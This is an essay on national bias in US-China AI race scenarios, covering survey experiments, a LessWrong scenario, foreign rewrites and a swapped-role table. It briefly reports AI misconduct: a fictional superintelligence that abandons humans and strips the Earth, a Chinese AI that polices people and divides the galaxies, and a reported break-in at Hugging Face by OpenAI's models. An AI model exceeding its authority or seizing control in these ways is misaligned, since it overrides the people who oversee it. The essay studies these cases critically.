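Readers may still think of a real country when a scenario leaves its rival unnamed. *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* (2023) reports that about 20 per cent of respondents in Brazil, China, Japan, Sweden and Ukraine thought of a specific country even when encouraged to think about countries in the abstract. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe how people who learn one fact about an imaginary country guess others. For instance, calling a country a democracy changes where they think it is. If a scenario describes a one-party state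 with huge factories that trails Country A by six months in AI, most readers will probably think of China.

Disguising the country properly would mean removing the chip controls, Taiwan and the ruling party, which the story often depends on. Invented countries are therefore most useful for explaining a general mechanism, such as why two careful governments might race, and are a poor basis for advice about export controls.

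### Letting the other country lead

An author can instead name the countries and write one version in which the rival leads and another in which the two are level. Comparing the versions helps to separate what a country does because it is behind from what it does because of who governs it.

One of the people who worked on *AI 2027* wrote a story of this kind over three Sundays in 2025 and posted it on LessWrong. It follows a single path to 2032 and then splits into two branches. In the first, an American company discovers a far more efficient type of algorithm and has a superintelligence within a year. In the second, progress is slower and comes from AI systems that learn on the job, so China's industry has time to affect the outcome. By 2032 China has 200 million robots and the United States has 40 million. Two years later a Chinese company pays $500 for computing power that costs an American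 company $2,500.

In the branch where the United States leads, the company's AI loves people at first, then loses interest in them and eventually uses the Earth for raw material. In the other branch, the Chinese AI does what its makers want. The United States surrenders, and the AI proposes to give 90 per cent of the galaxies it can reach to a civilisation based on Confucian and Daoist ideas, with a cult of personality around the party's leaders. Everyone else shares the remaining 10 per cent, though some Americans the AI considers irredeemably reckless get far less. People are mostly free, although an AI police force prevents suffering and the building of rival AIs. The author tentatively considers this close to the most likely outcome if China wins, and adds that the outcome could be much worse.

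The second branch changes who escalates. The two governments have been secretly sabotaging each other, but the United States becomes bolder once it expects to lose. China discovers the attacks and blockades Taiwan, and the United States later attacks Chinese data centres with smuggled drones. In the 2022 LessWrong post, China was the country that was behind, and it also turned to force. Together the two stories suggest that being behind explains much of the aggression, though both are invented.

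However, readers cannot tell from the story what difference a Chinese lead would make, because the two branches also differ in how fast AI progresses. The author thinks that fast progress favours the United States and makes AI harder to control, while slow progress favours China and leaves more time for safety work. To compare the countries, readers would also need a slow branch in which the United States wins and a fast one in which China wins.

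The ending also fails the swap test. An American superintelligence that filled the universe with worlds based on Puritan ideas would seem strange, and in the American branch the AI has no national culture. The Chinese AI's worlds draw on Confucius, presumably because Western readers associate him with China.

A reader of the post thought that China pushes the United States aside too easily in it, because even a country that has fallen far behind could build cheap and terrible weapons and protect itself by threatening to use them. The reader added that other scenarios make the same mistake in America's favour. This is a good example of applying one standard to both countries.

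Extra versions take time, and the public may remember only the most dramatic one, as happened with the climate pathway RCP8.5. An author who has time for only one more version could write one in which the two countries are level. With no lead to defend, it is harder to cast one country as the rightful winner and the other as the challenger.

### Governments, companies and people

A sentence such as "China steals the weights" attributes the theft to 1.4 billion people as if they were a single actor. An author can instead name whoever acts, such as an intelligence service that copies the weights, a company that publishes its model, or leaders who argue about both.

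The evidence for this technique is better than for most of the others. Altier and Kane (2023), in *How politicians talk about hostile countries*, analysed State of the Union addresses and presidential debates from 1990 to 2018. When American politicians of either party mentioned an adversary, they spoke of it as a single person 64 per cent of the time. In three experiments with several thousand people, this way of speaking made Americans more willing to support broad sanctions and indiscriminate military strikes. Apparently, it made the country seem more united, so its citizens seemed to share more of the blame.

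Americans and Chinese people both thought worse of a rival nation's people when the news named the country instead of its leader. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Nation or The Leader?*, ran five studies during the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In one, 301 Americans read six headlines that began with either "Russia" or "Putin", then rated the Russian people from −4 (very bad) to +4 (very good). The average rating was −2.17 after the "Russia" headlines and −1.60 after the "Putin" ones. In another, 300 Chinese participants read that either "the US" or "Biden" was pouring fuel on the fire by sending arms to Ukraine. Their opinion of Americans fell by 1.35 points when the text named the US and by 1.06 when it named Biden.

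These differences are modest, and participants had read just a few headlines. A long scenario might have a larger or smaller effect. Wang and colleagues also found that the effect shrank when participants first compared the two wordings or first gave their opinion of the leader. People already knew that a government and its citizens are different, but needed a reminder. A scenario could remind readers early on, for example by showing Chinese citizens who disagree with the decision that drives the plot.

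Naming a leader instead of a country is not always more accurate. As Wang and colleagues point out, Vladimir Putin could not invade a country by himself. "Xi steals the weights" would still attribute a state's action to one imagined mind. Naming an agency is usually better, but the author has to know which agency would do it. Separating companies from the state can also go too far, since Beijing has pressed some laboratories to make their models work well on Chinese chips. Where there is evidence that the state gave an order, the story should include it.

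### Reviewers who know the country

An author who does not know which agency would act can ask someone who does. A specialist who reads the language can write or review the rival's part, which helps most against mirror-imaging. The analysts who dismissed the signs of a South African bomb were often those who knew least about South Africa. Knowing the language also helps because an author who read the *Qiushi* essay only in English could build a plot on "intelligence explosion", though the Chinese phrase can have a weaker meaning.

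Reviewers tend to correct the details of a draft and leave its plot alone, as the China chapter of *AI 2027* suggests. It would be better to describe the situation to a specialist, ask what the Chinese government would do next, and only then show them the draft.

People can know a country well and still portray it unfairly. In 1976 the CIA allowed a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, to reassess Soviet aims using its secret files. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, and its organisers had chosen members known for a gloomy view of Moscow. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it had. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines, but still suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

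An author should look for reviewers who disagree with one another. Such reviewers may be hard to find, and some take a risk by helping. A researcher in Beijing cannot speak freely about how the Communist Party would behave in a crisis, and many scientists of Chinese descent in the United States have felt unsafe in their work.

### Scenarios written from elsewhere

Sometimes a foreign author responds without being asked. Two days after the Citrini memo described an AI-driven crash in the United States, the venture capitalist Bob Chen published a Chinese edition, *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, on a personal blog (Chen, 2026). Chen keeps the American crash, with unemployment at 10.2 per cent, and asks why China has escaped it.

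The scenario's joke is that China's supposed weaknesses have saved it. Office workers doing demanding work in competitive private firms make up less than 4 per cent of its labour force. Officials settle matters in unrecorded meetings that produce only a sheet of paper with a few lines on it, so AI cannot learn from their conversations. AI also cannot ruin China's sellers of standard subscription software, because Chinese companies never bought much of it. The big apps block one another's AI agents, and an attempt to agree on common rules fails over dinner.

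Chen shows how much the crisis that Citrini called "global" depended on American conditions. Whether AI that can do office work causes mass unemployment depends on how many people do such work and whether their employers keep digital records. An American author could have looked this up but had little reason to wonder about it. Chen's account of slow adoption also agrees with Jeffrey Ding's research on Chinese businesses.

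A foreign scenario can also have a national bias. In Chen's version, China's main trouble is an embarrassingly large surplus from selling AI services, while the United States uses its remaining military advantage to secure other countries' resources. One reader of the English translation called the piece "self congratulatory". The complaint is partly fair, because only the United States turns aggressive. But it misses some of the irony, since a bureaucracy too antiquated for AI to understand is a mixed compliment.

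Authors outside the United States and China have less reason to ask which of the two wins. The Canadian scenarios specify the number of developers but not their nationality, and the British ones cover whom Britain would depend on. European and Canadian authors still have interests, since their countries are allies of the United States, and they may exaggerate what their own governments can do. Their scenarios are most useful when read alongside an American and a Chinese one about the same year, because readers can then see what each author assumed.

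### Separating advice and inviting refutation

An author who wants a particular policy may unintentionally make the rival behave in whatever way justifies it. One remedy is to write the scenario first, leave the home government's response blank, as the British officials did, and put the advice in a separate document. The author can then show the scenario to someone who opposes the policy. If that reader accepts the scenario and rejects only the advice, the author has kept the two separate.

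The evidence for separating description from advice comes from experience, not experiments. *AI 2040: Plan A* mixed the two, and its team later wished they had separated them better. The drawback of separating them is that a description without advice may seem pointless. Saffron Huang wanted *AI 2027* to come with recommendations for this reason, and publishing both at once under different titles would satisfy her without blurring them.

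The author can also state what evidence would show an assumption to be false. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, American intelligence analysts must distinguish facts from assumptions and, where appropriate, list developments that would change their judgement. A scenario's author could do the same in a few lines. For example, an author who assumes that Chinese laboratories stay four to eight months behind until 2030 could say that the assumption is wrong if two official tests in a row find a Chinese model level with the best American one, or if two in a row find a lag of more than a year.

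Assumptions about intentions are harder to test, but they can be tested. The 2022 post assumes a substantial chance that one country would use radical means, including force, to stop the other from reaching human-level AI. If so, we might expect smaller setbacks to bring smaller threats of force. China responded to the American chip controls with economic measures, subsidising its own chipmakers and restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths. This counts somewhat against the assumption, but losing a race to human-level AI would be a far greater setback.

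Such routines may not improve the author's own judgement. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami and colleagues published an experiment with 50 intelligence analysts on Heuer's method of weighing evidence against several explanations. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and the analysts trained in it skipped some of the steps. But readers can check a stated test themselves, so it helps them even if it doesn't help the author. The author risks being publicly wrong.

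### A trajectory rewritten

The second trajectory in the 2022 post, in which China catches up, is short enough to cover in full. The first column of the table below paraphrases it sentence by sentence, and the second repeats the paraphrase with the countries swapped.

| Paraphrase | Roles swapped | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The US leads in AI research and chips and is close to human-level AI. | China leads in AI research and chips and is close to human-level AI. | **Fair.** The swapped version has less evidence behind it, but either lead is possible, and an assumption needs no more. |
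| China threatens a military or cyber attack on American AI facilities. | The US threatens a military or cyber attack on Chinese AI facilities. | **Unsupported.** An American reader would immediately ask what drove the president to this. The original gives China no particular reason either. |
| The US ignores the threat. | China ignores the threat. | **Unsupported.** A government that hears such a threat would at least move its defences or pick up the telephone. |
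| China does not attack, but secretly tries to slow the American programme or steal its technology. | The US does not attack, but secretly tries to slow the Chinese programme or steal its technology. | **Supported, but one-sided.** Both countries spy, and the US has sabotaged a rival's nuclear programme. In the original, only China starts. |
| The US retaliates covertly or with restraint, in proportion to what China did. | China retaliates covertly or with restraint, in proportion to what the US did. | **Unfair.** "Restraint" and "proportion" are verdicts. Few Americans would accept them about China without knowing what China had done. |
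| The retaliation fails, and both countries can deploy human-level AI. | The retaliation fails, and both countries can deploy human-level AI. | **Fair.** The outcome is the same for both. |

Four of the six sentences need work. The corrected version below keeps the conflict, including the Chinese threat and the theft.

> Suppose that in early 2035 an American company is eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory and close to human-level AI. The White House has arranged for the armed forces to use the new model first. Chinese military planners do not know what the Americans will do with it, and they prepare for the worst. In March, China's foreign ministry warns that using the model against Chinese command systems would be an act of war. A general adds on television that data centres are legitimate targets, and American officials disagree about whether he had permission to say so. The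 president moves air defences to three data centres. She declines an offer of talks because Beijing wants development to pause during them. In May, Chinese intelligence officers bribe a contractor and copy the model's weights. The Americans find out in June. US Cyber Command shuts down the cooling at the data centre in Inner Mongolia where engineers are installing the copy, and a nearby town loses its electricity. Chinese hackers then black out part of northern Virginia for two days. By December both countries have human-level AI, and neither has finished the safety tests that its own scientists asked for.

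China still threatens first and steals, but it now has a reason to be afraid, and the president makes a choice she could have made differently. Readers learn what each side did without being told how to feel about it, and some will still find the American response proportionate.

The new version is also still fairly plausible after a second swap. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, American spies broke into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei, and American agencies have accused Chinese hackers of preparing to disrupt power and water systems. One sentence is harder to swap, because officials in Washington often air their disagreements in the press, whereas readers might never learn that officials in Beijing had disagreed about an American general.

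The corrected version is longer than the six-sentence one, and its details make it less likely to come true, although many readers will find it more convincing. Its author should say that the refusal to talk matters and that the contractor and the town are incidental.

### When equal treatment misleads

The sentence about disagreeing officials is hard to swap between the two countries because their political systems differ. An author who has learned to look for bias may be tempted to hide such differences. For the sake of balance, a scenario might have a Chinese newspaper expose a secret military AI project and force the party's leader to resign. That would misrepresent Chinese politics and mislead anyone designing an agreement, because inspections matter more in a country where the press cannot expose a violation.

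Journalists have made a similar mistake. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. In their sample, 53 per cent of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were causing the warming and the view that natural variation could explain it, though most climate scientists held the first. Each article may have seemed fair, but together they gave readers the wrong idea of what scientists thought.

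Fairness means applying the same standard of evidence to both countries, even if the results are unequal. Suppose, as an invented example, that an author finds ten accusations of AI theft against China and four against the United States, and includes only those supported by at least two independent sources. If six of the ten and three of the four pass, a fair account has six Chinese thefts and three American ones. Cutting the Chinese thefts to three to make the portrayal equal would hold accusations against China to a stricter standard. Authors also have to choose between consistent standards and equal portrayals when they write about chips and safety. For example, a scenario that gave Chinese laboratories as many advanced chips as American ones in 2026 would remove the main reason for the American lead.

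Applying the same standard to every country can still mislead if evidence is easier to get in one than in another. As of 2025 most leading Chinese laboratories had not published any safety evaluations, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness if even careful laboratories there rarely publish. Suppose that half of all laboratories are careful and that careless ones never publish. If 80 per cent of careful laboratories publish, a laboratory that has published nothing has a 17 per cent chance of being careful. If only 30 per cent of them publish, the chance is 41 per cent. Before calling a laboratory careless, an author needs to ask how much evidence would be visible if it were careful.

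Outsiders can avoid this difficulty by running the same test on both countries' models. CAISI did this and found that a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did, which is better evidence than a laboratory's silence. A scenario can therefore fairly show a Chinese company releasing a model with weak safeguards and a criminal misusing it. It should show American failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, on the same terms.

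A real difference between two countries supports only some claims about how they would act. China's one-party system is good evidence that its government would censor news of an AI accident, but weak evidence that it would start a war over AI. American courts and newspapers are good evidence that an abuse of AI by the president might come to light, but they did not stop the United States from secretly attacking Iran's centrifuges. Anyone writing a story set in 2035 also has to decide whether those courts and newspapers are still independent, and should tell readers if the plot depends on that assumption.
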